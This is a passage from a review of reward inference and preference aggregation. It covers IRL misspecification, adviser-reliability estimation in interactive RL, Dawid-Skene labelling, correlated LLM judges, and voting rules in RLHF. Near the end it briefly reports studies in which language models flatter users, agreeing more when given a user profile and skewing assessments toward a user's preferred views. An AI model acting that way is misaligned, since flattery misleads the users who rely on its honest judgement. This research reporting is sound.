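Economists have long dealt with the same problem when they infer preferences from choices. Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that economists assume people maximise expected reward given their beliefs. Economists also often treat the discount factor as known and sometimes fix the reward of one option in advance. Such assumptions can be useful even if they aren't exactly true. Rawat and Rust describe a project that inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the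 quality of recommended routes by 16% to 24%. Travellers usually have a clear goal and know their options, so it is reasonable to assume their choices roughly reflect what they want.

Designers also need to assume something about people's mistakes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies someone who is still learning a task and whose average regret shrinks towards zero. In general, their behaviour reveals only which action they prefer in each situation, not how the other actions compare. An agent observing them can estimate the full reward if it assumes Boltzmann rationality, which means that the probability of an action grows exponentially with its value. The Bradley-Terry model applies this rule to choices between two options. The paper points out that real people can't follow the rule perfectly, since they would need to know the exact value of every action.

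### When the model of a person is slightly wrong

Any model of how people choose will be somewhat inaccurate. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) works out which inaccuracies matter. A learner can be wrong about how noisy a Boltzmann-rational person's choices are without harm. Suppose a rater's choices imply that output A's reward is 1 point higher than output B's. A learner that assumed raters were twice as noisy as they are would infer a gap of 2 points, but it would still rank A above B.

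By contrast, a tiny error in the discount factor can ruin the result. Suppose a person values a point on the next step at 0.9 points now, but the learner assumes 0.89. The learner could infer a reward that includes a payment of 890 points for entering a certain room and a charge of 1,000 points one step later. With a factor of 0.89, these cancel out:

890 − 0.89 × 1,000 = 0

The added reward and penalty therefore don't change what the learner predicts the person will do. But if an agent uses the inferred reward with the correct discount factor of 0.9, it loses 10 points on each visit and may avoid the room for no reason. With a larger reward and penalty, this loss can outweigh everything the person cares about. Skalse and Abate prove that any error in the discount factor, however small, can have such effects. Small errors about what each action leads to can have them too.

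Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They also found that a tiny difference between the model and the person can produce a huge error, but their example requires the person to deviate on exactly the actions that the learner happened to record. They then added a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, it means that raising the reward for an option never makes a person turn away from it. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla, for instance, won't switch to vanilla because the chocolate gets better. Under this condition,

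expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × average error in the model of the person

where c measures how strongly the condition holds. Halving the error in the model therefore halves the limit on the error in the reward.

To test this with real people, the team recorded ten players of Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The learner had to infer the pad's position from this behaviour. Its errors were large when it modelled the players as near-perfect pilots, but shrank steadily as the team brought that model closer to how the players really flew.

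Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume a single reward fits the data best, which is rarely true, and don't show how often their condition holds. Hong and colleagues themselves give a simple navigation problem where the condition fails. The experiment was also an easy case, because only the pad's position was unknown. A learner that can vary only this number can't add hidden rewards and penalties like those in the room example. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards might avoid their negative results, but the true reward must still be among those allowed.

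Less contrived errors can matter too. In the simulations for *Human irrationality* (2021), a learner treated short-sighted people as if they were Boltzmann-rational. In one case, a person who looked at most four steps ahead went to a nearby reward because they couldn't see a distant one. The learner assumed the person had considered both, so it concluded that the nearby reward couldn't be much worse than the distant one. Across the simulations, using the wrong model of the person harmed the learner's conclusions far more than the person's irrationality did.

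A learner can also be wrong about which options a person had. For example, if a rater picks the less bad of two poor answers, a learner that wrongly assumes good answers were also available may infer that the rater likes the chosen one. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites research showing that this error can be catastrophic.

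A learner could try to infer people's biases from data instead of assuming a model. Hong and colleagues report that earlier researchers tried this using demonstrations of several similar tasks and concluded that it is difficult without some prior knowledge of the biases.

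## Estimating a source's reliability while learning from it

An agent that can learn from something besides the feedback is better off than the robot in the mirror world. In interactive reinforcement learning, the agent receives both a reward from its environment, such as a game score, and advice from a person or program. If the designers trust that reward, it can serve as the reference that the theorems require, and the agent can use it to estimate how often its adviser is right.

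### From "right" and "wrong" marks to a policy

*Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) introduced Advise, an algorithm that much of the later work builds on. A teacher watches the agent and sometimes marks an action "right" or "wrong". Earlier methods turned these marks into extra reward, so someone had to decide how many points a "right" was worth. Advise instead treats each mark as evidence about whether the action is the best one in that situation.

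Two numbers describe the teacher. C is the consistency of the feedback, here meaning the probability that a mark is right. L is the probability that the teacher marks an action at all. For each action in each state, the algorithm also computes D, the number of "right" marks minus the number of "wrong" ones. If an action is as likely as not to be optimal before any feedback, then afterwards

probability that the action is optimal = Cᴰ / (Cᴰ + (1 − C)ᴰ)

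Suppose an action has three "right" marks and one "wrong" mark, so D = 2. If C is 0.8, the action is 94% likely to be optimal. If C is 0.5, the marks carry no information and the probability stays at 50%. If C is 0.2, the teacher is usually wrong, and the same marks lower the probability to 6%.

In Advise, each "right" mark multiplies the odds that an action is right by C / (1 − C), where C is the probability that a mark is correct, and each "wrong" mark divides them by the same amount. With C = 0.8 the factor is 4, so starting from even odds, two extra "right" marks give odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of 94%. Because only the difference counts, 102 "right" marks and 100 "wrong" ones also give 94%. But a teacher who is right 80% of the time would almost never split their marks so evenly on one action. The marks are therefore evidence about C too, but Advise doesn't use that evidence because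 it takes C as given.

The agent also has its own policy, based on the rewards it has received. Advise multiplies the two sets of probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. Suppose the agent can move left or right, and its experience gives left a 30% chance of being best, while the teacher's marks give it a 94% chance. The combined probability is about 87%. If experience had given left only a 0.1% chance, the combined probability would be under 2%. The teacher's influence fades as the agent becomes sure of its own policy.

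Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger, with a simulated teacher that knew the best action in every state. They scored each method by how much it improved on learning without feedback, where 1 is the maximum possible reward. When the teacher marked every Pac-Man move correctly, Advise scored 0.77 and the best of three older methods scored 0.58. When only 55% of the marks were right, the feedback had almost no effect on Advise, which scored −0.01, while the older methods scored between −0.33 and −2.87. Judging by the text, the results table prints the settings for this case over the wrong column. One of the older methods did better than Advise in Pac-Man when C was 0.8 and the teacher marked half the moves.

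Advise was given the true value of C in these tests. In another test, C was 0.8 but the algorithm was set to use 0.55, which made the feedback almost useless. Setting it to 1.0 sped up learning in both games but is risky, because a single mistaken mark then rules out the best action until correct marks outnumber it. Griffith and colleagues warn that this can produce a worse policy when feedback is rare, and they suggest estimating C during learning.

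### Estimating C from the agent's own experience

Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, did this with expectation-maximisation, a method for estimating two unknowns that depend on each other. Here, the agent would know C if it knew which actions were best, and it could work out more about which actions are best if it knew C. For each marked action, the algorithm works as follows:

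1. It starts with C = 0.5.
2. It calculates P, the probability that the action is the best one, from the current C, the marks and the agent's own policy.
3. It sets C to the share of marks that it expects were right: (P × number of "right" marks + (1 − P) × number of "wrong" marks) / number of marks.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until C stops changing.

Suppose the action with three "right" marks and one "wrong" mark has only one alternative, which has no marks. If the agent's own policy makes the marked action 90% likely to be best, the first estimate of C is (0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1) / 4 = 0.70, and repeating the estimation raises it to 0.74. If the policy makes it 10% likely, the same marks give a C of 0.26. If the policy has no preference, C stays at 0.5 however many marks arrive. The agent's estimate of the trainer's reliability therefore depends on what it has learned from the environment.

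The algorithm averages these estimates over the situations the agent encounters to get one C for each trainer. It gives more weight to situations that have many marks or in which the agent has learned large values for the available actions. Values start near zero, so a large value is a rough sign of experience.

Yamagata and colleagues tested this in the small Pac-Man game with eight simulated trainers, whose true C ranged from 0.2 to 0.9. Each trainer marked 20% of the moves. All eight estimates converged to the true values, and the agent learned faster than both an agent without feedback and one that assumed C = 0.8 for every trainer. In tests with a single trainer, wrongly fixing C at 0.8 severely damaged performance. If a trainer's true C is 0.2, two more "right" marks than "wrong" ones should lower an action's probability to 6%, but an agent that assumes 0.8 raises it to 94%.

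Once the agent knows C, a trainer who is always wrong is as useful as one who is always right, because there are only two possible marks and the agent can reverse each one. Trainers with a C of 0.2 and 0.8 gave nearly identical results, and those closest to 0.5 helped least. This symmetry disappears when advisers name an action instead of judging one, since in a game with four moves, an adviser who always names a bad move rules out only that move.

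A single C per trainer can also hide systematic error. A trainer might mark 95% of moves correctly when the ghost is far away but always be wrong when it is close, which is 10% of the time. Their C would be about 0.86, so the agent would trust them even when the ghost is close. Yamagata and colleagues suggest estimating C separately for different groups of states.

The formula also assumes that each mark is an independent test of the action. *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) points out that someone who misjudges an action once may well misjudge it again. If C = 0.8 and a teacher mistakenly approves a bad action three times, the formula gives that action a more than 98% probability of being the best.

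### Checking advice against the agent's own choices

An agent that learns from camera images rarely encounters exactly the same state twice, so it can't count marks for each one. Lin, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Explore, Exploit or Listen*, used a different approach in a copy of the block-building game Minecraft. A neural network estimated the value of each action from the image on the screen, and an adviser could suggest an action. A component called the arbiter decided which to follow, using three checks:

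- **Exploration.** The agent sometimes acts at random. It always does so for the first 600 training episodes, and the probability then falls to 1% by episode 2,000.
- **Confidence.** The agent relies more on the adviser when the network's prediction error is high. At the highest error so far, it always passes this check and looks to the adviser. The probability is about 46% when the error has fallen to a tenth of that level and 30% when it has fallen to a hundredth.
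- **Consensus.** The probability of taking advice rises by 0.4% each time the adviser and the network choose the same action, and falls by 0.2% each time they differ. A further 0.1% adjustment pulls it towards one half.

The last two adjustments together mean that the probability climbs above one half only if the adviser and the network agree at least half the time. (The printed formula would instead push the probability to 1 or more after any agreement, which looks like a misprint.)

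The agent had to find an object in a maze, losing a point for each step and gaining 100 for picking it up. On a hard map, an agent with perfect simulated advice learned faster than the network alone, and its results varied less between training sessions. On an easy map, advice made no difference. When half the suggestions were wrong, the agent did as well as the network alone. This may be partly because the network learned only from the environment's rewards, so bad advice could waste time but couldn't teach it that a bad action was good.

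The consensus check was less successful. It slightly slowed learning when the advice was perfect, and it appeared to cancel the benefit of the advice as accuracy fell. Lin and colleagues call its value "unclear", partly because a few sessions that timed out had a large effect on the averages. Their simulated errors were also unusual, since the adviser could keep telling the agent to walk into a wall.

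A more basic weakness of testing advice by agreement is that the agent may be wrong. Suppose the agent has learned to turn left into a dead end and the adviser keeps suggesting that it turn right. Each disagreement lowers the probability of taking the advice, so the agent becomes less likely to turn right and discover its mistake. The confidence check can fail similarly. An agent that always takes the same poor route may predict the result very accurately, so a low prediction error doesn't mean it has a good policy.

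Expectation-maximisation shares this weakness. In the example above, an agent that wrongly considered an action only 10% likely to be best would give the trainer a C of 0.26, then treat the trainer's approval as a reason to avoid the action. These methods are most likely to reject advice where the agent is wrong, which is where advice is most valuable. The agent can recover if it keeps exploring and the rewards correct its policy. This seems to have happened in the Pac-Man test, where all eight estimates ended up right, but recovery is less likely in a large environment where the agent may never find the better route on its own.

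### Judging advice by its results

An agent could instead compare the rewards it gets with and without the advice. In *Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2018) gave an agent four ways of using a teacher's feedback, such as adding it to the reward or letting it influence the choice of action. The agent kept a running estimate of the total reward per episode under each method, and chose the methods with higher estimates more often.

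In one test, the team added learning without feedback as a fifth option, then made the other four give wrong guidance from episode 200. The agent detected the change and adapted. With this approach, the agent can also identify correct advice that contradicts its policy, because following that advice produces a higher score. But one score covers a whole episode of advice, so it doesn't show which suggestions were bad.

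The rewards also have to be comparable. In *Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning*, Mesto and Cruz (2025) had an agent choose among five simulated teachers by the total reward credited to each so far. The teachers had all learned to reach the same goal, but with different rewards. In 93% of interactions, the agent chose a teacher with a goal reward of 5 and a penalty of 0.05 per step, although another had a goal reward of 100.

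Mesto and Cruz explain this as caution, because small penalties keep a teacher's total high during early failures. That can't be the whole explanation, since a third teacher had both a smaller penalty (0.01) and a larger goal reward (10), and the agent rarely chose it. A running total depends on the size of a teacher's rewards and on how often the agent has chosen that teacher, so it is a poor measure of how good the teacher's advice is. Scoring every teacher by the same environment reward, averaged over the times the agent followed that teacher, would avoid both problems.

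### Advisers whose reliability changes

People get tired and sensors wear out, so C may change while the agent is learning. Asmar and Kochenderfer (2025), in *Learning to Trust*, treat the adviser's reliability as a hidden fact about the world that the agent keeps estimating. The adviser's level of rationality is 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10. If three actions are worth 5, 4 and 3 points, a level-0 adviser suggests each a third of the time, a level-1 adviser suggests the best one 67% of the time, and a level-5 adviser almost always does. The agent updates its probability for each level after every suggestion. It can also assume a 5% chance per step that the level has changed, so old evidence gradually counts for less.

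The team tested this in Tag, a game where the agent has to catch a target that it usually can't see. The table gives the average reward per round:

| Adviser's level | Agent ignores advice | Agent follows all advice | Agent knows the level | Agent estimates the level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10.7 | −13.7 | −8.0 | −8.0 |
| 2 | −10.7 | −7.7 | −4.9 | −5.0 |
| 5 | −10.7 | −3.3 | −2.8 | −2.8 |

The agent did almost as well when it had to estimate the adviser's level as when it knew the level. Advice from the level-1 adviser harmed an agent that always followed it but helped one that weighed it properly.

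Allowing for change can make an agent waste time on a useless adviser, though. In a version where the agent had to ask for advice and each request took time, an agent that assumed the adviser's level was fixed soon stopped consulting a random adviser, asking only 0.33 times per round. An agent that assumed the level might change kept checking, asking 5.75 times per round, and scored lower (−12.6 compared with −11.3). But it adapted much faster when the adviser's level did change.

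This method largely avoids the problem of rejecting advice that contradicts the agent's policy, because the agent starts with a complete and correct model of the game. The agent knows what to do in every state but not which state it is in. If the adviser unexpectedly suggests going west, the agent can conclude that the target is probably to the west, rather than that the adviser is unreliable. Most learning agents have no such model, and an error in the model could again make good advice look bad. The advisers were also simulated, although one followed a simple rule that didn't match the agent's assumptions and still helped.

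### Accuracy and frequency

Accurate advice is usually worth more than frequent advice. The formula behind Advise shows why. Each mark changes the logarithm of the odds by ln(C / (1 − C)), and correct marks outnumber incorrect ones by an average of 2C − 1 per mark. This gives

average evidence per mark = (2C − 1) × ln(C / (1 − C))

The result is 1.76 for C = 0.9 and 0.08 for C = 0.6, so one mark from a teacher who is right 90% of the time provides as much evidence as about 22 marks from one who is right 60% of the time. If C is 0.5, the marks provide no evidence. The calculation assumes independent errors and a known C, so repeated marks from a real person would usually provide less evidence.

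Experiments with agents that don't correct for C support the same conclusion. In *Improving interactive reinforcement learning*, Cruz, Magg and colleagues (2019) simulated a robot that had to clean a table with advice from a previously trained agent. When the adviser gave advice a quarter of the time, advice that was 75% or 80% accurate was hardly better than none, while advice that was 95% accurate worked about as well as perfect advice. Giving advice more often made little difference, and at 75% accuracy it slightly reduced the reward. Bad advice was so harmful because one wrong move could end the task in failure. Robots that followed only a quarter of the advice did better when it was often wrong.

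Mesto and Cruz varied the accuracy and availability of advice together in a grid world where the goal moved every ten episodes. Accuracy explained 31% of the variation in performance and availability 21%. They report that advice became useful once both reached about 0.6, a lower threshold than in the cleaning task. An agent without advice almost never kept up with the moving goal, so even mediocre advice helped. The required accuracy therefore depends on how well the agent would do alone and on how harmful a wrong action is.

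*Extending Policy Shaping to Continuous State Spaces* (Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz, 2021) adapted Advise to neural networks and tested it on a simulated robot arm. The algorithm was given the true value of C, but it still gained little from weak feedback. When all the feedback was correct, the method improved learning by 16%. At 75% accuracy the gain was 4%, which could have been chance, and at 60% there was none.

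An adviser's performance on a task is a poor guide to how accurately it teaches. The best-performing agent that Cruz and colleagues trained nearly always took the shortest route through the task, so it had never visited some of the states in which a beginner might need help. An agent with a lower score had explored both possible routes evenly, and the agents it taught learned faster and received more reward.

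Language models make it easy to ask for advice at every step, but doing so can hurt an agent's performance. In *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating*, Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan (2026) used two small language models to advise an agent on two simple navigation tasks. Agents that always asked did significantly worse than agents that never asked, because bad suggestions kept overriding a policy that was improving.

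The team's remedy was a controller that predicts the adviser's possible answers and asks only if the expected benefit justifies the request. The agent then estimates a range for the value of each action. It follows a suggestion only if the bottom of that action's range is close to the top of the best range and its own average estimate for that action is at least as high as for the action it would otherwise take. On one task, this improved the return slightly, by about 0.03, with about 80 requests instead of 3,400. On the other, it made no measurable difference.

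The controller's judgement doesn't seem to explain the gain. A simple rule that made the same number of requests early on did about as well, and removing the test based on value ranges had no clear effect. That test also relies on the agent's estimates, so an agent with a mistaken range could reject good advice.

### Simulated teachers and people

Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulated advisers. *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding* (November 2026) still used advisers that were right 100% or 90% of the time and gave advice at a fixed frequency of 0.5. Simulation lets researchers set C exactly, but real people differ from these advisers in important ways.

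Cederborg and colleagues tested Advise with 26 volunteers, who watched recordings of Pac-Man and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. A simulated teacher marked the same moves. The table shows the average score while the agent learned from each set of marks over 1,000 games:

| Source of feedback | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
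| Volunteers | 462 | 413 |

The team had expected the simulated teacher to do better, but it knew only one winning strategy and marked many other good moves as wrong, while people approved of several ways to win. Yu and colleagues found the same advantage for ten volunteers in Pac-Man and gave the same explanation. In their second task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, human feedback helped only slightly, probably because people struggle to judge such fast, continuous movements.

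People also stayed silent about 30% of the time. The agent learned better when it treated silence as approval, even when the volunteers had been told that silence would mean disapproval. This may not show what people mean by silence, because the recorded moves were better than random ones, so treating all of them as approved would also have helped.

These studies show that human marks can be useful, but they don't test whether an agent can estimate a person's reliability. Cederborg and colleagues set C to 0.7 for everyone. Asking people how accurate they are may not help much. In *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020), people who suggested actions considered their advice more accurate than people who judged actions afterwards considered theirs, apparently because the agent seemed better at following suggestions.

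The method that Yamagata and colleagues use could underrate accurate volunteers because it assumes that each state has only one best action. Suppose two moves are equally good, the agent values them equally, and a teacher marks both "right" every time. The algorithm then treats half the marks as wrong and sets C, its estimate of the teacher's reliability, to 0.5 for that state, the same score as a teacher who answers at random.

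## Combining sources that disagree

When several people or models judge the same outputs, their judgments often conflict. A team without an environmental reward to check them against has to decide what the conflict means. If raters disagree about whether an answer gets a date right, some of them are wrong, and the team can try to work out which. But raters who disagree about whether a joke is too crude may each be reporting their own view accurately, and the team then has to decide how to weigh those views. Standard RLHF treats both kinds of disagreement as noise, so it settles conflicts over values by a rule that nobody deliberately chose, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026).

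### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

The usual method for questions with a right answer comes from Dawid and Skene's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979). They wanted to estimate how often each observer makes errors in patient records when nobody knows the true answers.

Their model assumes that each item has one true label, which stays hidden. Each annotator has a confusion matrix, a table that gives the probability of each possible answer for each true label. For instance, when output A is better, an annotator who dislikes taking sides might answer "A" 45% of the time, "tie" 50% and "B" 5%. The matrix can therefore describe a personal bias as well as an overall error rate. The algorithm is a form of expectation-maximisation:

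1. It guesses the true labels, usually by majority vote.
2. It estimates each annotator's confusion matrix by comparing their answers with the guesses.
3. It recalculates the probability of each true label, giving more weight to annotators who seem more accurate.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal judge the same 100 pairs without ties, and each has a single accuracy instead of a full matrix. All three agree on 34 pairs. Ann disagrees with the other two on 18, Ben on 24 and Cal on 24. Measured against the majority, Ann is right 82% of the time and the others 76%. If either output is equally likely to be better, the probability that Ann is right when she stands alone is

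0.82 × 0.24² / (0.82 × 0.24² + 0.18 × 0.76²) = 0.31

The next round counts each of those 18 pairs as 31% right for Ann instead of simply wrong, which changes everyone's accuracy:

| Round | Ann's accuracy | Ben's and Cal's accuracy | Chance that Ann is right when alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 82% | 76% | 31% |
| After 1 update | 78% | 70% | 41% |
| After 5 updates | 77% | 64% | 51% |
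| Final | 90% | 60% | 80% |

The final estimates overturn the majority on all 18 pairs because Ann agrees with each of the others on 58 pairs, while Ben and Cal agree with each other on only 52. If people's errors are independent, the person who agrees most with everyone else is probably the most accurate. A real team would need more than 100 pairs, because a gap between 58 and 52 could easily be due to chance.

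Accuracies of 10% for Ann and 40% for the others would fit the same answers equally well. The algorithm avoids this mirror-image solution only because it starts from the majority vote.

### When most annotators share an error

Now suppose Ann is still right 90% of the time, but Ben and Cal always choose the longer output, which is better in 60% of pairs. Ben and Cal agree on everything, and Ann agrees with them on 58% of pairs. The algorithm rates Ben and Cal as 100% accurate and Ann as 58% accurate, so it gives the best annotator the lowest rating.

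Model judges share errors to a surprising degree. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven companies decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which a standard formula converts into a number of independent votes:

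effective votes = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of items, while its best member alone was right on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine gave the same answer, they were wrong 9% of the time. Across four datasets, Dawid-Skene and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11% of the accuracy gap between actual and independent panels, even with access to the right answers.

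Kohli deliberately included many items that people disagree on, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable minority readings. But the panel also scored lower than its best member on an easier task (88.7% versus 91.2%). *JABER* (2026) describes newer methods that try to separate the quality of an output from factors that sway several judges at once. These methods need some basis for telling the two apart, since both make judges agree.

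### Applying the model to preference data

In July 2026, Huang, Zong and colleagues applied the Dawid-Skene model to language-model training in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*. Their method, RGPO, estimates each annotator's confusion matrix and the most probable true label for each pair (A, B or a tie). It drops the ties and weights the remaining pairs by how strongly the reliable annotators agree, from about 0.5 for an even split to 0.88 for a unanimous vote.

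The team combined RGPO with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, and with two variants, SimPO and IPO. The baselines used the same training but gave every annotator an equal vote. One dataset, MultiPref, has 10,461 comparisons from 227 annotators, and the other, HelpSteer2, has 11,824 comparisons from six. The table shows how often a model judge preferred the trained model's answers to those of an older GPT-4 model, adjusted for length, first with equal votes and then with RGPO:

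| Data and method | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 30.3% | 49.1% |
| MultiPref, DPO | 35.6% → 38.3% | 50.8% → 52.0% |
| MultiPref, SimPO | 60.5% → 63.3% | 73.1% → 80.1% |
| MultiPref, IPO | 42.0% → 42.9% | 54.6% → 55.8% |
| HelpSteer2, DPO | 28.8% → 31.8% | 44.3% → 46.4% |
| HelpSteer2, SimPO | 28.6% → 40.3% | 31.0% → 38.5% |
| HelpSteer2, IPO | 38.7% → 38.8% | 47.6% → 48.2% |

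RGPO raised all 12 scores, typically by two or three points. Four of the 24 scores on the team's other measures fell slightly. On HelpSteer2, every trained version of Qwen still scored below the untrained model, so RGPO only made the drop smaller there. HelpSteer2 also doesn't record who gave each answer, so the team used each answer's position in the list as a stand-in for the annotator, but a position may not correspond to a person.

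Most of the benefit came from the new labels, which alone raised the score by 1.9 points in a test with DPO, while the weights alone raised it by 0.2. RGPO labelled 29% of MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 12% under equal voting, so part of the gain may come from dropping contested pairs rather than from knowing which annotators are reliable. Removing the pairs that annotators felt least sure about helped less than RGPO did. A closer comparison would remove the same number of pairs as RGPO, chosen only by how evenly the votes split.

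RGPO assumes that each pair has one true preference, so it can rate someone with an unusual but sincere view as unreliable. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) shows how much this assumption matters for safety ratings. Its fitted Dawid-Skene model implied that raters called a truly safe item safe only 50% to 61% of the time. The raters may have been close to guessing, or many may have sincerely objected to items that the model classed as safe. Dawid-Skene can't represent sincere objections, so it reduces differing opinions to a single label.

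### Circular majorities

If people want different things, a majority vote may not produce a coherent ranking even when every voter has one. Suppose three people rank three outputs:

| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | A | B | C |
| Eli | B | C | A |
| Fay | C | A | B |

Dana and Fay prefer A to B, Dana and Eli prefer B to C, and Eli and Fay prefer C to A. The majority preferences form a circle, although each person's own preferences are consistent. Whichever output the team chooses, two of the three people would prefer the same alternative. As with one judge's circular preferences, the Bradley-Terry model gives all three outputs the same reward.

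*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that with at least three raters, a circle among the outputs becomes almost certain as the number of outputs grows. The proof assumes that people rank outputs independently and partly at random, so it doesn't show how common circles are among real raters. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treats measures such as accuracy and running time as voters that rank language models, and finds circles in 51 of the 57 subjects on a knowledge test.

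### What pooled comparisons reward

Pooling can also mislead when there is no circle. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects feedback but isn't an input to the reward model, such as a rater's income or the instructions they followed. They prove that a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on such data ranks outputs by their Borda count, named after an eighteenth-century voting rule:

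Borda count of an output = average probability that people prefer it to another output

Halpern and colleagues prove that when the rewards fit the data as well as possible, outputs that win more often have higher rewards. At the best fit, each output's predicted average win rate equals its actual one, since otherwise changing its reward would improve the fit, and the predicted win rate rises with the reward. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give any output any score.

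The Borda count records how often an output wins but not how much is at stake. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States pay for college. Suppose the information costs 80% of users 1 point by wasting their time and gives the other 20% a benefit of 20 points. On average, including it is worth

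0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = 3.2 points

But 80% of comparisons favour leaving out the grant, so the reward model learns to score answers that omit it higher by ln(80/20), or about 1.4. Training then makes the chatbot less likely to mention the grant.

The comparisons would look the same if low-income students gained only 2 points, but then leaving the information out would be better on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that uses only comparisons can always rank options correctly by average benefit. They add that giving less weight to extreme preferences can be good, because catering to people with the most extreme views could be dangerous.

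With three or more options, the Borda count can also overrule a majority. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), three people rank blue first, then red, then green, and two rank red first, then green, then blue. Red wins 7 of its 10 comparisons, blue 6 and green 2. Red therefore gets the highest reward, although three of the five people put blue first.

The paper calls this counterintuitive, but red may be a sensible compromise, since nobody ranks it last and two people rank blue last. Halpern and colleagues say that the Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers, at the risk of letting bland answers beat distinctive ones.

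Green's influence is harder to defend, since green is nobody's first choice. Without green, blue beats red by three votes to two. The choice of outputs to compare can therefore decide the winner. Language models often produce many near-copies of one answer, so this can happen by accident.

Raters can also exploit the rule. If blue's three supporters falsely ranked red below green, blue would have 6 wins, green 5 and red 4.

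### Modelling the spread of preferences

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that gives each answer a range of scores instead of one. They tested it on HH-RLHF, in which some raters chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The model didn't know which criterion lay behind each label. The team then used jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, and measured how often each reward model preferred the harmful answer to a safe one:

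| Reward model | Harmful answer preferred | Correct on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| One score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, using the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range of scores, using the bottom 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The range helped only when the team cautiously judged each answer by a score near the bottom of it. This approach is most useful when a dataset mixes several criteria and nobody recorded which one each rater used. The main objection is that a range shows how much people disagree, but not who disagrees or how to resolve the disagreement. Using the lowest scores lets the harshest raters veto an answer. That may be right for dangerous instructions, but it could also suppress a frank medical answer that a few raters disliked.

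### Different policies for different people

If some users want short answers and others want long ones, an agent can give each group the length it prefers. Personalisation works best in cases like this, where one user's answer affects nobody else. It is harder in practice because each person provides little feedback.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, therefore sort users into a few groups and train one policy for each group. Like Dawid-Skene, their algorithm alternates between assigning each user to the group whose reward model best predicts their labels and retraining the reward models. In simulations, 30 users each labelled 50 or 100 clips of a moving robot as good or bad. Training three or five group policies served users better than training one shared policy or one policy per user, both on average and for the worst-off 30%. This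 advantage largely remained when the researchers altered 16% or 28% of the labels. But all the simulated users cared about the same three qualities in different proportions, and real people may be harder to group.

The main objection to personalisation is that it can turn into flattery. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that models often agreed with users more when they had a stored profile of them, though GPT 5.1 was an exception. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that skewed their assessments of philosophers towards the user's preferred school of thought. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) warns against satisfying every preference and mentions personalisation within bounds. Setting those bounds is again a decision for the whole group.

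### Explicit voting rules

A team can also choose its voting rule openly. One option is a maximal lottery, which picks outputs at random, with probabilities set so that no alternative beats it on average in majority comparisons. For the circle above, it would pick A, B and C each a third of the time. If one output beats every other head to head, the lottery always picks it, so it would pick blue in the colour example whether or not green was available. Nash learning from human feedback trains a language model towards the same goal.

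*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) compares methods by the worst-case ratio between the best possible average benefit to users and the average benefit the method achieves. When people nearly always choose what benefits them more, this ratio is at least about twice as large for ordinary RLHF as for Nash learning. RLHF's ratio can be far larger when training includes the usual penalty for drifting from the original policy. No method that collects one comparison per person can guarantee a lower ratio than Nash learning.

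The best argument for an explicit rule is that people can inspect and debate it. The main objection to majority-based rules is that they still don't account for how much the outcome matters to each person. A maximal lottery would always leave out the Pell Grant information, because 80% of users prefer responses without it. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) describes methods such as MaxMin-RLHF that give priority to the worst-served group. These methods could keep the information, but they could also let a small group with extreme demands determine the outcome for everyone.

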